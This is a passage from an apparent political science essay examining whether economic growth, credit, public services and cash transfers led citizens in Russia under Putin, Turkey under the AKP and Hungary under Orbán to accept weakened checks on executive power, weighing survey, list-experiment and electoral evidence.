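The method can overstate or understate Putin's support. Respondents who support none of the four might say "one", because answering "zero" would reveal that they don't support him. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, the team's 2015 memo for PONARS Eurasia, calculates that his support would be only 44 to 47 percent if everyone who said "one" was hiding in this way, though the researchers think this implausible. They also tested whether people undercount when a list gets longer by asking about Fidel Castro, since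 Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him. Castro got 60 percent when they asked directly and 51 percent from the list, so the similar gap for Putin probably came from the method too.

When the team repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, 63 to 69 percent of respondents supported Putin when asked directly, but the list estimates were only 40 to 54 percent. The list estimates were also lower for Castro (34 percent, against 56 when asked directly) and the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev (39 against 61), so the gap for Putin doesn't by itself show that many people were now lying. Frye and colleagues think it more likely than not that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated, though they say they can't be definitive. They now warn other researchers not to read a gap as evidence of lying unless they have also tested a name people have little reason to lie about.

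Nobody ran these experiments during the boom. The 2015 round came less than a year after Russia annexed Crimea, when Putin's ratings were high for reasons that had little to do with wages. The results make it more believable that Russians were answering honestly in the 2000s, when repression was milder, but don't show it directly. PONARS Eurasia's *Why we should be confident that Putin is genuinely popular in Russia* acknowledges that many sincere supporters could still abandon him at the slightest provocation. Koneva's *The Ratings Game of Vladimir Putin* (2025), which discusses more recent polls, attributes his high approval partly to apathy and the lack of any alternative.

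### Was there a "social contract"?

Commentators often say that Putin and the Russian public had a social contract, under which people stayed out of politics and he let them get richer. Taken literally, this implies that Russians knew what they were giving up and would have objected if they hadn't been getting richer, but neither has to be true for ordinary economic voting, in which people support a leader because the economy is doing well.

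If Russians had expected a stronger economy in return for accepting weaker checks on the president, Putin should have needed better economic performance than Yeltsin to earn the same rating. Treisman finds that the economy explains most of the difference between the two presidents' ratings, which suggests that any such effect was small, although he did not set out to measure it. Russians also rated the political system higher as it became less free. Its score in the New Russia Barometer surveys never rose above 38 under Yeltsin, but it went from 37 in 2000 to 65 in 2004, according to Church Life Journal's *The Puzzle of Putin's Popularity*.

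Polls from late 2010 offer slightly more direct evidence on whether Russians accepted a more powerful executive in return for rising incomes. Putin's approval was 74 percent among Russians who wanted society to have more control over the authorities and 85 percent among those who wanted stronger authorities. The first group is the more likely to have made such a trade, since they backed him despite wanting more control. But Treisman's figures do not show that they did so because of their incomes, and the small gap between the groups suggests that views about state power had only a modest effect on how people rated him.

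Russians could also approve of Putin without wanting his power to be unchecked. In early 2008 his approval was near 80 percent, but fewer than a third of Russians wanted him to be president for life. Nearly half the country therefore approved of him without endorsing a lifetime presidency. These people are easier to describe as satisfied with a leader in good times than as having agreed to accept unchecked power in exchange for prosperity.

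Russians did, however, believe that the state owed them certain benefits. Wengle and Rasell (2008), in *The Monetisation of L'goty*, describe a system of free or discounted transport, medicine, housing and utilities that covered 27 percent of the population in 2003. The Soviet state had granted most of these benefits for service or merit, for example to war veterans and long-serving workers, and recipients saw them as earned. In summer 2004 the government passed a law to replace many of the benefits with cash. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the payments ranged from $7 to $100 a month.

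The law took effect on 1 January 2005, and within days pensioners were blocking roads. Wengle and Rasell cite a count of more than 55 protests that month, half of them with over 1,000 people. RFE/RL (2005) called them the largest social protests since Putin came to office. Putin had taken credit for the boom but tried to avoid responsibility for the cuts, with officials in Moscow blaming regional governments for the trouble.

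The pensioners whom RFE/RL described were demanding their benefits back, less than four months after Putin had announced the end of elections for governor. Their revolt over lost benefits is weaker evidence for the idea of a contract than it looks, because the benefits were older than Putin's presidency and recipients thought they had earned them by work or war service, not by keeping out of politics. People also tend to fight harder over a bus pass they use every day than over an election every few years, whether or not they have agreed to give up the election.

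The episode is better evidence for the commitment problem, because the loss of one check on the government made it easier to cut a benefit. In the 1990s the Communists and other opposition parties in the Duma had blocked welfare reforms. Once United Russia had its majority, the government could push the law through its last two readings within four days. Pensioners could still protest, and Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Russian pensioners reverse welfare cuts* reports that their protests won part of what they demanded.

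## Growth, credit and public services: Turkey under the AKP, 2002–2017

Turkey's healthiest growth came years before most of the dismantling of checks on executive power, whereas in Russia incomes were rising fast while Putin removed such checks. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), a religious conservative party, won the election of November 2002 with 34 percent of the vote, and its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, became prime minister the following March. The party won 47 percent in 2007 and almost 50 percent in 2011. If benefits led people to accept what Erdoğan did later, either their gratitude for the early growth lasted a long time or something else, such as easy credit, new housing or aid to the poor, kept them loyal.

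### The economy and the lost checks

Most of the economic figures in the table come from *The Ups and Downs of Turkish Growth, 2002-2015* (Acemoglu and Ucer, 2015). The last column is the sum of Turkey's scores for political rights and civil liberties from the watchdog Freedom House. *Why did Turkish democracy collapse?* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2020) charts these scores year by year. A fully free country would score 100.

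| Period | Economy | Checks on the government | Freedom score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Income per person grows by almost 6 percent a year. Inflation, about 80 percent on average in the 1990s, falls to single digits. | Reforms backed by the European Union widen civil liberties and reduce the army's power. | 65 (up from 53 in 2002) |
| 2007–2011 | Growth slows in 2007, the economy shrinks by about 5 percent in 2009, then it grows by nearly 9 percent a year in 2010–11. | The army threatens a coup and backs down (2007). A referendum changes the top courts (2010). Ministers gain powers over independent regulators (2011). | 63 |
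| 2012–2015 | Growth is slower again. Income per person rises by little more than 3 percent a year over 2007–14 as a whole. | Police crush the Gezi Park protests (2013). The government removes police, prosecutors and judges after a corruption inquiry (from December 2013). | 53 |
| 2016–2017 | Inflation is back in double digits by early 2017. | After a failed coup, Erdoğan rules by decree and purges the state (from July 2016). A referendum creates an executive presidency (April 2017). | 32 |

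In the September 2010 referendum, 58 percent of voters approved a package of constitutional amendments. The amendments enlarged the Constitutional Court and the board that appoints and disciplines judges, and changed who chose their members. They also let citizens take complaints about their rights to the Constitutional Court and let public employees sign collective agreements. Voters had to accept or reject the package as a whole, so a "yes" does not show what they thought about the courts. Riedl and colleagues describe much the same technique in omnibus bills.

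Turkey's score fell most steeply after 2015, when it stood at 53, the same as before the AKP took office. Over the next two years it dropped by 21 points. By the end of 2017 the government had purged 150,000 public employees, arrested 60,000 people and closed 1,500 civil society organisations. In April 2017, while emergency rule was still in force, 51.4 percent of voters approved replacing the parliamentary system with a presidency that faced weak checks.

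### Two kinds of growth

Acemoglu and Ucer divide the period at about 2007. In the first phase, roughly half of the growth in income per person came from gains in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Private investment rose from 12 to about 22 percent of GDP, mostly through spending on machinery and equipment. Provincial cities such as Konya and Gaziantep began to catch up with the richer west. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, fell from 42 percent in 2003 to about 38 in 2008.

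From 2007 productivity almost stopped growing. The rebound of 2010–11 came from stimulus. The central bank cut its main interest rate by more than ten percentage points, and government spending rose from 13 to nearly 16 percent of GDP. Government spending accounted for about a tenth of growth in the first phase and a quarter in the second. The country saved less and borrowed more from abroad, largely to pay for consumption.

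Acemoglu and Ucer think institutions explain both phases. After a severe financial crisis in 2001, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pushed Turkey to give its central bank more independence, control its budget and open public procurement to competition. A caretaker government began these reforms, and the AKP inherited them. The prospect of joining the European Union then gave the party a reason to keep reforming and some protection against the army. As that prospect faded and the party's rivals weakened, it went back to discretionary government, for instance by exempting more and more contracts from the procurement law.

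If they are right, the government was dismantling institutions that had helped make people richer. Voters who accepted this in return for prosperity were giving up part of what had produced it, though that would have been very hard to see at the time.

Acemoglu and Ucer call their account speculative, and five good years are limited evidence. *The EU*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports an objection from the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik that Turkey grew no faster than other developing countries even during the boom and benefited from unusually favourable conditions abroad. The dispute matters less for whether growth bought public acceptance than for economic history, because Turks could credit the AKP with the boom whether or not it had caused it, much as Russians credited Putin with theirs.

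### Whether earlier gains bought later tolerance

*Political Economy of Turkish Democracy* describes a "synchronous rise and fall" of Turkey's democratic and economic fortunes after 2002. That looks closer to the reverse of what the simplest version of the idea that prosperity buys acceptance of power grabs would predict, which is that a leader can get away with the most when people are doing best.

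This pattern is not clear-cut, however. The 2010 referendum and the 2011 election both took place during the rebound, when the economy was growing by nearly 9 percent a year. A family with a new job or a new car had no particular reason to discount that growth, even if economists may call it low-quality. Even the slower growth of 2007–14 raised average income by more than a quarter over the period. Some scholars also date the concentration of power earlier. Progress in Political Economy's *Decoding the repertoires of authoritarian neoliberalism in Turkey* argues that observers of the AKP's "golden age" missed a reorganisation of the state around the executive that was already under way.

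There is good evidence that the early economic gains won votes. In a 2008 poll cited by Acemoglu and Ucer, about 85 percent of AKP voters said they had chosen the party because of the economy. Kozal, Karacuka and Haucap find that the party's vote share rose in periods of growth, although terrorism, region and sociocultural group also affected it. But in 2007 and 2008 these voters did not yet have much to forgive, because they were rewarding a government that had brought inflation under control and, on most measures, made the country freer.

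The votes that growth won for the AKP may have helped it consolidate power later even if voters never accepted its power grabs. They gave the party parliamentary majorities, which let it control appointments and promotions in the courts and the bureaucracy. Acemoglu and Ucer note that judges and officials had never been independent, and that their allegiance moved quickly from the army to the AKP. On this account, the government needed less public consent by the time it turned on its critics than it would have needed in 2003.

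Early gains could also have directly made people more tolerant of later power grabs, if they remembered the inflation and the crisis before the AKP and thought the opposition would bring both back. To show this, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether those who gained most before 2007 objected least after 2013. The 2008 poll can't show it, because it asked people only why they had voted for the party.

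### What reached households

Much of the improvement came through public services. As interest payments on the government's debt fell, health care's share of public spending rose from 11 percent in 2002 to 17 percent in 2007, and education's rose from about 10 percent to almost 14. In 2005 the government brought the hospitals of the workers' insurance fund under the Health Ministry, which opened them to people insured under other schemes. It also expanded the Green Card, a means-tested programme of free health care that began in 1992. According to *Welfare Provision as Political Containment*, the card eventually covered 12 percent of the population. Life expectancy and infant mortality moved rapidly towards rich-country averages, with large gains in rural areas and among poorer households.

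Credit also reached people higher up the income scale. Household debt rose from about 2 percent of GDP in 2002 to close to 20 percent by 2013. Low inflation made long loans possible, and very low interest rates after 2009 made them cheap, which helps explain why Erdoğan kept pressing the central bank to cut rates. Banks did not ask borrowers how they voted, so credit could win acquiescence only as growth does, by pleasing people, or by leaving them with debts to repay that made political upheaval look risky.

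Voters could more easily connect roads and housing with the party. In 2003 the government began a large expressway programme. In *Expressway to Votes*, Akbulut-Yuksel, Okoye and Turan (2023) used differences in when and where the roads were built and found that construction won the AKP votes. People can drive on an expressway however they vote, so this is evidence that visible public works raise support even when voters don't risk losing the benefit.

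The state's Mass Housing Administration, TOKİ, dates from 1984 but became the main actor in the housing sector only after legal changes in 2003 and 2004 (Sarica 2012). It answered to the prime minister's office, and by 2011 all of its construction was exempt from the procurement law. In *Does housing create votes?*, Marschall, Aydogan and Bulut (2016) compared TOKİ projects with the AKP's results in 900 municipal districts across three mayoral elections between 2004 and 2014. They took account of the usual explanations of Turkish voting, including the economy, old party loyalties and the divide between the centre and the periphery. Those explained some of the party's success, but housing projects predicted it better.

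AKP support may have brought provinces public housing as well as resulting from it. *Redistributive Consequences of Competitive Authoritarianism*, by Caspi, Dann and colleagues, finds that after Erdoğan became president in 2014, provinces that voted for the AKP received more TOKİ contracts. The paper allows for lasting differences between provinces, so the finding does not simply reflect some provinces always having both strong AKP support and more construction. The flats did not necessarily go to the poor. Bianet reports a 2024 study by Istanbul's municipal planning agency, then under an opposition mayor, which found that 80 percent of the TOKİ projects completed in the city over ten years were for the upper and middle classes. Voting for an AKP mayor who has brought new housing is also poor evidence of whether someone would accept a weaker constitutional court.

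Social assistance also grew, and officials had discretion over much of it. Istanbul's municipality gave out about 475,000 food stamps in 2006 and almost 2 million in 2013. In Ankara, the number of families receiving food, coal and other goods rose from 37,000 in 2001 to 400,000 in 2008, with the aid going especially to areas where the AKP was strong. Monthly spending by the state's social assistance foundations rose from 124 million lira in February 2008 to 317 million a year later, just before local elections.

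Turkey's national conditional cash transfers, which had school and health requirements like those of Mexico's Progresa, followed a different pattern. Aytaç (2014), in *Distributive Politics in a Multiparty System*, studied 878 districts from 2005 to 2008 and found that the government spent disproportionately more where the AKP's main challenger was ideologically close. He had expected this because he thought a government could learn more about which voters it might win over from multiparty elections than from two-party ones. If the main challenger is another conservative party, its voters already agree with the AKP about most things and should be fairly easy to win over. The same money would probably win fewer votes where the challenger is ideologically distant.

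If a transfer is strictly programmatic, equally poor families should be treated the same no matter who the local runner-up is. Aytaç's result therefore suggests that political discretion shaped even a programme with formal rules. It also differs from the finding by Stokes and colleagues that loyalists are the main beneficiaries, although Ankara's coal fits that finding well. The study doesn't measure whether the families changed their votes. Targeting makes this hard to measure, as *Who Buys Vote buying* points out.

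### Fear of losing the benefits

Esen and Gumuscu see these benefits as central to why democracy collapsed. They describe how the party, business owners and the urban poor depended on one another. The government gave state contracts and other favours to friendly businesses, which paid for campaigns, sympathetic media and Islamic charities. Charities and municipalities gave aid to the poor, who in turn voted for the party. More than 1.5 million local activists identified families in need and coordinated the delivery of aid.

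Their argument then uses two concepts from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The cost of toleration is what a government and its supporters stand to lose if they let the opposition compete and win. The cost of suppression is what the government loses, such as votes, by silencing its opponents. As the coalition came to depend on favours, its leaders risked prosecution if they lost an election, and its supporters risked losing their benefits to others. This raised the cost of toleration. It also lowered the cost of suppression, because supporters shared the leaders' fear of defeat and stood by the government when it repressed critics.

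Svolik's trade-off depends on a fear of losing benefits, and Esen and Gumuscu report that AKP activists spread this fear. It also helps with the timing problem, because people can fear losing a benefit long after incomes stop rising quickly, and may well fear this more when there is less new money to distribute.

Surveys provide strong evidence that AKP voters accepted repression. Among them, 92 percent called the Gezi protests a conspiracy against the government. In 2017, 66 percent thought the purge of civil servants was appropriate and 89 percent supported the confiscation of certain firms. The evidence that they accepted repression because of benefits is weaker. In 119 interviews in two Istanbul districts, many AKP supporters said they backed the party because of substantial material gains, but the interviews took place in 2011 and 2012, before the worst of the repression. In a 2015 survey,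 47 percent of AKP supporters said people like them had gained more than other groups in material terms over the past five years, while 64 percent said people like them had gained more say in the country.

None of these surveys compares AKP voters who received housing or aid with AKP voters who didn't. If both groups approved of the purges equally, dependence on benefits would explain little of that approval. Some answers may also reflect party loyalty. After the nationalist MHP allied with the AKP, MHP voters became much more likely to say that their group was doing well. The alliance may have brought them jobs and contracts, but people also tend to feel better about their place in the country when their side is in power.

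### Religion, status and security

Many AKP voters had non-economic reasons to want the old checks on government gone. For most of the twentieth century, the army, the courts and the secular elite had kept religious conservatives at a distance from power. Erdoğan spoke of "Black Turks" and "White Turks" and counted himself among the Black Turks. The army had overthrown or forced out several elected governments, and in 2007 it threatened to do so again over a presidential candidate whose wife wore a headscarf. The next year the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the AKP. Someone who voted to change that court in 2010 may have felt she was defending her vote and needed no material reward to do so.

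Akkoyunlu and Öktem (2016), whose argument Esen and Gumuscu summarise, trace the AKP's authoritarian turn to this insecurity. Esen and Gumuscu reply that the party had beaten the army and the judges by 2011, so fear of them can't explain why it became more repressive afterwards, or why its voters went along. The objection is a good one, but it assumes that the party stopped being afraid once it had won. Insiders cited by Acemoglu and Ucer say that AKP leaders had packed their bags in April 2007 because they expected to go to prison. Acemoglu and Ucer suggest that the leaders may have concluded that they had to tear down the institutions behind their enemies as well. The fear also had some basis, since there was another coup attempt in 2016.

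These motives are hard to separate from material ones. Arbatli and Arbatli find that patronage links with religious civil society helped AKP mayors stay in office. A food parcel from a religious charity is both aid and a sign of belonging. In 2019 an AKP member of parliament warned that merchants, small shopkeepers and women who cover their hair would suffer if the party lost.

The two elections of 2015 allow a rough comparison of the explanations. The government's social spending in February 2015 was four times that of a year earlier, and just before the June election the government paid a one-off allowance in 44 provinces. The AKP won 41 percent of the vote in June and lost its majority. It would perhaps have done worse without the money. Over the summer the ceasefire with the Kurdish militants of the PKK collapsed, and in October a bombing in Ankara killed about 100 people. In the repeat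 election in November the party won 49.5 percent. Household incomes did not change enough in five months to explain a gain of more than eight points. Fear of violence and a wish for single-party government are likelier causes.

The 2017 referendum was the closest thing to a direct vote on whether to accept weaker checks on executive power. The AKP and the MHP, whose leaders both backed the new presidency, had won 61 percent between them in November 2015, but the "yes" vote was about ten points lower. Much of the gap probably came from MHP voters, whose party had split over the plan. Istanbul and Ankara, where the AKP's municipal aid had grown greatly, both voted "no", as New Politics' *Yet Another Turkish Election* notes. City totals can't show how the families who received the aid voted, and those families may have voted "yes".

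## Cash transfers and controlled prices: Hungary, 2010–2022

In Turkey, the healthiest growth came before most of the power grab, but in Hungary, Orbán's government weakened the main checks on its power while the economy was stagnant, before the large benefits came. His party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. Orbán therefore didn't need to win a referendum, but he did need voters to keep giving him majorities.

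| Term | Checks weakened | Benefits to households | Fidesz's list vote at the next election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | A new Media Council supervises the media (2010). The Constitutional Court loses most of its power over tax and budget laws (2010) and gains extra judges (2011). Parliament passes a new constitution and election law (2011). An amendment repeals the court's older rulings (2013). | Tax breaks for families with children (2011). Household energy prices fall by about a quarter (2013–14). | 45% (down from 53% in 2010) |
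| 2014–2018 | Allies of the government buy much of the private press. | Housing grants for families (2015). A one-off heating subsidy (2018). | 49% |
| 2018–2022 | Friendly owners give more than 400 media outlets to one foundation (2018). Parliament lets Orbán rule by decree during the pandemic (2020). | Rural housing grants and a village fund (2019). Tax refunds, a 13th month's pension, and price caps on fuel and basic foods (2021–22). | 54% |

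Batory (2014) points out that Fidesz did not disclose its plans for a new constitution or electoral system during the 2010 campaign, and that it passed both without support from other parties. Households got little in return at the time. The economy shrank in 2012, and the government raised regulated gas and electricity prices in 2011 and 2012. Benefits that came later can't have bought acceptance of these changes, but they may have helped Fidesz stay in office long enough to entrench them.

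### How the energy cuts worked

Energy bills were a hardship. Weiner and Szép (2022), in *The Hungarian utility cost reduction programme*, report that Hungarians paid the highest gas and electricity prices in the European Union in 2010, adjusted for purchasing power. By 2013 a quarter of households were behind on their utility bills.

The government moved the power to set household gas and electricity prices from the energy regulator to a ministry in 2010. It cut the prices of gas, electricity and district heating by 10 percent in January 2013 and by another 11.1 percent that November. It cut gas prices by a further 6.5 percent on 1 April 2014, five days before the parliamentary election, and made smaller cuts to electricity and district heating prices that autumn. Together the cuts lowered gas prices by 25.2 percent, electricity by 24.6 percent and district heating by 22.6 percent. Prices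 then stayed fixed, so they fell in real terms once inflation returned in 2016.

Foreign energy companies paid for the first cut in energy bills. In *The Hungarian government's struggle against foreign energy companies*, Sadecki (2013) explains that this suited the government because lower bills cost the budget nothing. The European Union was monitoring Hungary's budget deficit, so Orbán could not afford a large spending increase before the election. German and French firms controlled almost all gas and electricity distribution. Parliament forbade them to pass new taxes on to their customers, and one of them, RWE, halved its investment plans.

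The gas companies sued, and on 8 March 2013 a Budapest court ruled for them because the regulator had ignored the new taxes when it set prices. Orbán called the decision a scandal. Six days later, according to The Orange Files' *Government Public Utility Fee Cuts*, a private chronicle of his government's measures, parliament voted to replace the regulator with an authority whose price decrees companies could challenge only in the Constitutional Court, which Fidesz had already enlarged.

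In this case, the benefit gave people a direct reason to want a check removed, because a family that wanted cheaper gas would have been worse off if the ordinary courts had kept their power over prices. Fidesz encouraged people to see the constitution in the same way. On 11 March, the day parliament passed its amendment repealing the Constitutional Court's older rulings, the party launched a petition defending the price cuts, titled "Hungary Will Not Give In!". According to Sadecki, the petition suggested that critics of the constitutional changes were protecting foreign capital. The argument resembles Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which poor voters drop checks that the rich can exploit, with energy companies as the rich. But most of what Fidesz did to the courts, the media and the election law had no connection with gas bills.

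The cuts lasted partly through luck. Gas import prices were high when the government made them, but fell from 2014 and stayed fairly low until 2020. Weiner and Szép think the market would then have justified further reductions, which the government did not make. When the German company E.ON began selling gas below the official price, it came into conflict with the government. So for some of this period, price control was not keeping household gas prices below market levels.

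### Who gained most

Everyone paid the same reduced price, so people who used more energy saved more. Families who heated with firewood or coal gained little, because the permanent cuts covered only their electricity and perhaps their cooking gas. These families were more likely to be poor, and the price of their fuel rose by about half between 2010 and 2018. The wider programme helped them with heating only once, when the government gave households 12,000 forints (about €40) each, or the equivalent in fuel, before the April 2018 election.

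Weiner and Szép measured the unevenness by splitting each year's change in household energy use into the effects of prices, fuel mix, energy's share of household budgets, total spending and population. They then isolated the price effect for the fuels the programme covered. Between 2013 and 2018, this effect added 13.2 petajoules of consumption, about 5 percent of what households use in a year. When their yearly figures are added up by income group, the richer half of the population accounts for about two-thirds of the extra energy.

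This measure leaves out families that kept their heating unchanged and spent the saving on food, so the richer half may have received more or less than two-thirds of the money saved. Estimates of the total saving vary widely. The Hungarian Government (2015) claimed 334 billion forints for 3.8 million households over 2013 and 2014, or about 88,000 forints (€290) each. For 2013–2019, a ministry claimed 1,700 billion forints, while Weiner and Szép estimate 632.5 billion. The estimates depend heavily on what prices would otherwise have been. Bartha compares Hungary with other rich countries in *Energiaárak alakulása Magyarországon és az OECD államokban* and concludes that Hungarian prices would have fallen anyway, though later and by less.

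### An orange box on every bill

Political scientists call a politician's efforts to make voters attribute a benefit to him "credit-claiming". From February 2013 a decree required utility companies to print on each bill how much the customer had saved from the cuts, on a background of orange, Fidesz's colour. The consumer protection authority fined seven companies a total of 56.5 million forints (€185,000) for not using the required format. The firms that were losing money on the cuts thus had to advertise them for the government each month to almost every household in the country.

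Fidesz said that 2.3 million people signed its petition, but a year later it won fewer votes than that. Batory calculates that it lost over 625,000 of the 2.7 million list voters it had in 2010, or about 23 percent, despite the cuts, which she calls its most popular measure. It might have lost more without them, because many Hungarians had become poorer since 2010. Nobody can check this by comparing households that got the cuts with households that didn't, because nearly all households got them.

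Fidesz's victory also owed much to the new election rules. The new law cut the number of seats from 386 to 199 and abolished the second round of voting in constituencies, which had given opposition parties a chance to unite behind one candidate. *Mobilizing Rural Support* (Szabó and Reiff, 2025) reports that Fidesz took 96 of the 106 constituencies with 44 percent of the constituency vote because the opposition was split. Fidesz won 133 seats in total, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

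Observers from the OSCE (2014), a security organisation that monitors elections, found that biased media coverage and restrictive campaign rules had given Fidesz an "undue advantage". The Fundamental Rights Center, a Hungarian think tank, disputed this, saying that the new electoral system favoured whichever party was more popular and that the ruling parties would have won 61 percent of the seats under the old one (XpatLoop, *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds*, 2014). With that share, Fidesz would have kept its majority but lost the power to change the constitution alone. The estimate is rough, since parties and voters would have behaved differently under different rules. Still, it comes from a defender of the new system, and it suggests that the energy cuts did not win Orbán enough votes to keep that power under the old rules.

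### Housing grants and village money

Two later programmes left some places out, which allowed Szabó and Reiff to estimate the programmes' effect on votes. Both began in July 2019, three months before local elections.

The first, Rural CSOK, offered grants of 600,000 to 10 million forints (about $2,000 to $34,000) to buy, renovate or extend a home, with an optional cheap loan. It was for married couples with children in settlements that had fewer than 5,000 people and a shrinking population. Commercial banks decided on the applications under public rules, so it was largely a programmatic transfer. Szabó and Reiff find no sign that places loyal to Fidesz got more of the money.

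The Hungarian Village Program, by contrast, gave money to local governments for roads, clinics and community buildings. Any settlement with fewer than 5,000 people could apply, but a minister chose the winners without published criteria. For 14 of the program's 15 types of grant, Fidesz had, on average, done better than expected in the recipient settlements in 2018. This matches the finding by Stokes and colleagues that loyalists tend to benefit most. Each winning village had to put up a sign with the government's logo and the amount of the grant.

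The population limit makes a useful comparison possible. A village can't easily change its population, and a place of 4,900 people should not differ much politically from one of 5,100 except in what it can apply for. Szabó and Reiff therefore treat eligibility as close to random, once they allow for population, public-works jobs (which local officials could use to put pressure on voters) and other local conditions. They followed 3,000 settlements with fewer than 10,000 people through five elections before the programmes and one after, in October 2019. Their estimate of the effect is, in essence,

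$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in eligible places}) - (\text{change in ineligible places})$$

Before 2019, Fidesz's vote had moved in parallel in the two groups. The table shows the estimated effects of eligibility, in percentage points.

| Programme | Fidesz vote | Opposition vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural CSOK | +1.7 | No clear change | +2.6 |
| Hungarian Village Program | No clear change | −1.2 | −1.2 |

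The opposition did not lose votes where Fidesz gained them, and turnout rose, which suggests that the housing grants did not convert opposition voters. Szabó and Reiff conclude that the grants brought out core Fidesz supporters and people who had not been voting, while the village money led some opponents to stay at home. They estimate that each extra 10,000 forints (about $33) of Rural CSOK money per head raised Fidesz's vote by 1.6 points.

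That last figure is less reliable than the others. To calculate it, Szabó and Reiff use eligibility to predict how much money each place received, which amounts to dividing the gain from eligibility by the extra money. This works only if eligibility changes votes solely through money paid out, but they argue that it also influenced people who had not yet received anything. Two days before the election, the government reported that banks had approved just 1,500 applications and that families had received 1.8 billion forints. About 2 million people lived in the eligible settlements, so a gain of 1.7 points there means thousands more votes than approved applications. Most of the gain must have come from people who hoped for a grant or who liked the government's attention to villages.

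The gain could partly be due to something else about small places in 2019. Only one of the five earlier elections was local, so it is hard to rule out that villages had begun to vote differently in local elections. Almost every settlement in the sample could apply for village money, so the estimates for that programme depend on a comparison group of just 122 places.

Settlement totals can't show who changed their behaviour. Some opposition supporters may have switched to Fidesz while other people started voting for the opposition, leaving its total unchanged. The totals also can't show why opponents stayed at home. A new clinic may have made them less angry with the government, they may have decided that resistance was hopeless, or a mayor may have hinted that the village would lose its next grant if the result was bad. The reason matters a great deal for judging acquiescence, because only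 opponents in the first case have been won over. Szabó and Reiff say they can't rule out that officials used the money clientelistically.

This evidence doesn't test whether villagers accepted weaker checks on the government in exchange for the money. Fidesz had rewritten the constitution and the election law eight years before the October 2019 election, and nobody asked voters in that election about either. The result does show one way benefits can protect a power grab without changing anyone's opinion of it, which is by getting more of a leader's existing supporters to vote.

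### The giveaways before the 2022 election

In April 2022 Orbán faced a single opposition alliance for the first time. In a 2023 conference presentation, *Programmatic Subsidies and Democratic Backsliding in the EU*, Reiff, Szabó and Pepinsky put the stimulus package that preceded the election at 15 percent of GDP, about a third of which went directly to individuals. Families with children received income tax refunds of up to about two and a half months' average take-home pay. In February pensioners received a double payment that included the 13th month's pension, which an earlier government had abolished during the financial crisis. The government also capped fuel prices from November 2021 and the prices of some basic foods from February 2022.

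Reiff and colleagues surveyed 1,023 people that April. About 44 percent had received at least one of the payments, including nearly all of the oldest respondents. Recipients were no more likely than others to vote for Fidesz, or to vote at all. Religious identity and how strongly people expressed their religion explained most of the differences in their voting.

A list experiment, like those that tested Putin's popularity, suggested the opposite. Fidesz voters counted how many items on a list had affected their decision, and some were given a longer list that included receiving the tax refund or the extra pension. The results imply that the payments swayed about 20 percent of Fidesz voters. But the estimate was 21 percent among people who had received no payment and 18.5 percent among those who had. It is hard to see how the payments could have swayed so many people who never received them.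 Some may have been thinking of money that went to a spouse or parent, or the longer list may have led people to give higher numbers.

Reiff and colleagues suggest that the swayed voters could have decided the election. Fidesz won by about 54 percent to 34 percent, so this would be true only if almost all of them would otherwise have voted for the opposition. A smaller shift could still have denied Orbán his two-thirds majority.

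Two-thirds of the survey's respondents said that the subsidies had encouraged people to vote for Fidesz. Among them, 60 percent of Fidesz supporters and 17 percent of opposition supporters considered it appropriate to vote for the party for that reason. Both groups most often gave economic hardship as the explanation. Many Hungarians evidently believed that the government was buying votes, and many of its supporters did not mind. The survey did not measure whether those supporters would also accept an attack on the courts in return for the money.

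Three months after the election, the government announced that households using more than the average amount of gas or electricity would pay a much higher price for the excess. World energy prices had soared, and keeping the old price for everyone would have been extremely expensive. But people who had voted for Fidesz to keep their bills low would not vote in another parliamentary election for nearly four years.

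### Why payments win votes in some places and not in others

Studies of cash transfers in other countries disagree about whether such payments help incumbents. Uruguay's PANES programme (2005–2007) gave monthly payments to poor households, which the government selected using a cutoff on a predicted poverty score. In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) compared households just on either side of the cutoff. Those that received money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the difference persisted after the payments ended.

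Evidence from Mexico's Progresa suggests that its cash transfers did not win votes for the ruling party. The programme's designers randomly chose which villages would join early and which later, so researchers could compare the two groups' votes in the 2000 presidential election. An earlier analysis had found that the programme helped the ruling party, but the gain disappeared when Imai, King and Velasco Rivera corrected the data and statistical methods in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (2020). They also ran a large randomized experiment on a Mexican health insurance programme and again found no effect on support for incumbents.

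In Poland, the Law and Justice party promised families 500 złoty a month for each child after the first (and for the first child in poor families), and began paying in 2016. *When Populists Deliver on Their Promises* (Gromadzki, Sałach and Brzezinski 2022) compares municipalities that received different amounts per person because they had different numbers of children. It estimates that each $100 per person a year raised the party's vote share by nearly 2 percentage points in the 2019 parliamentary election.

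Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Respondents in the Uruguayan study said which government they preferred, and expressing gratitude in a survey is easier than changing one's vote. In Mexico, both groups of villages had joined Progresa by election day, so comparing them would miss any gratitude that early and late recipients felt equally, as well as support from people who approved of the transfers but had never received them.

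It probably also matters whether voters credit the government for the money. Uruguay's programme came from a left-wing coalition that had just won national power for the first time. Manacorda and colleagues argue that poorly informed voters took the payments as evidence of how much the new government cared about people like them. Polish voters could easily connect the child benefit with the party that had campaigned on it. Progresa's rules left politicians little discretion over who got paid, and Imai and colleagues see no good reason for voters to reward an incumbent for money he can't give or withhold. Hungary's housing grants also followed published rules, but they still seem to have helped Fidesz. The government had promoted them as its own gift to the countryside, on a village fund website that opened with a letter and photograph from Orbán.

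Timing is a less convincing explanation. Fidesz scheduled its gas cut, heating subsidy and double pension for the weeks or months before elections, and Law and Justice extended its benefit to all first children three months before the 2019 vote. But the support gained through PANES outlasted the payments, and Fidesz lost almost a quarter of its voters despite the well-timed gas cut of 2014.

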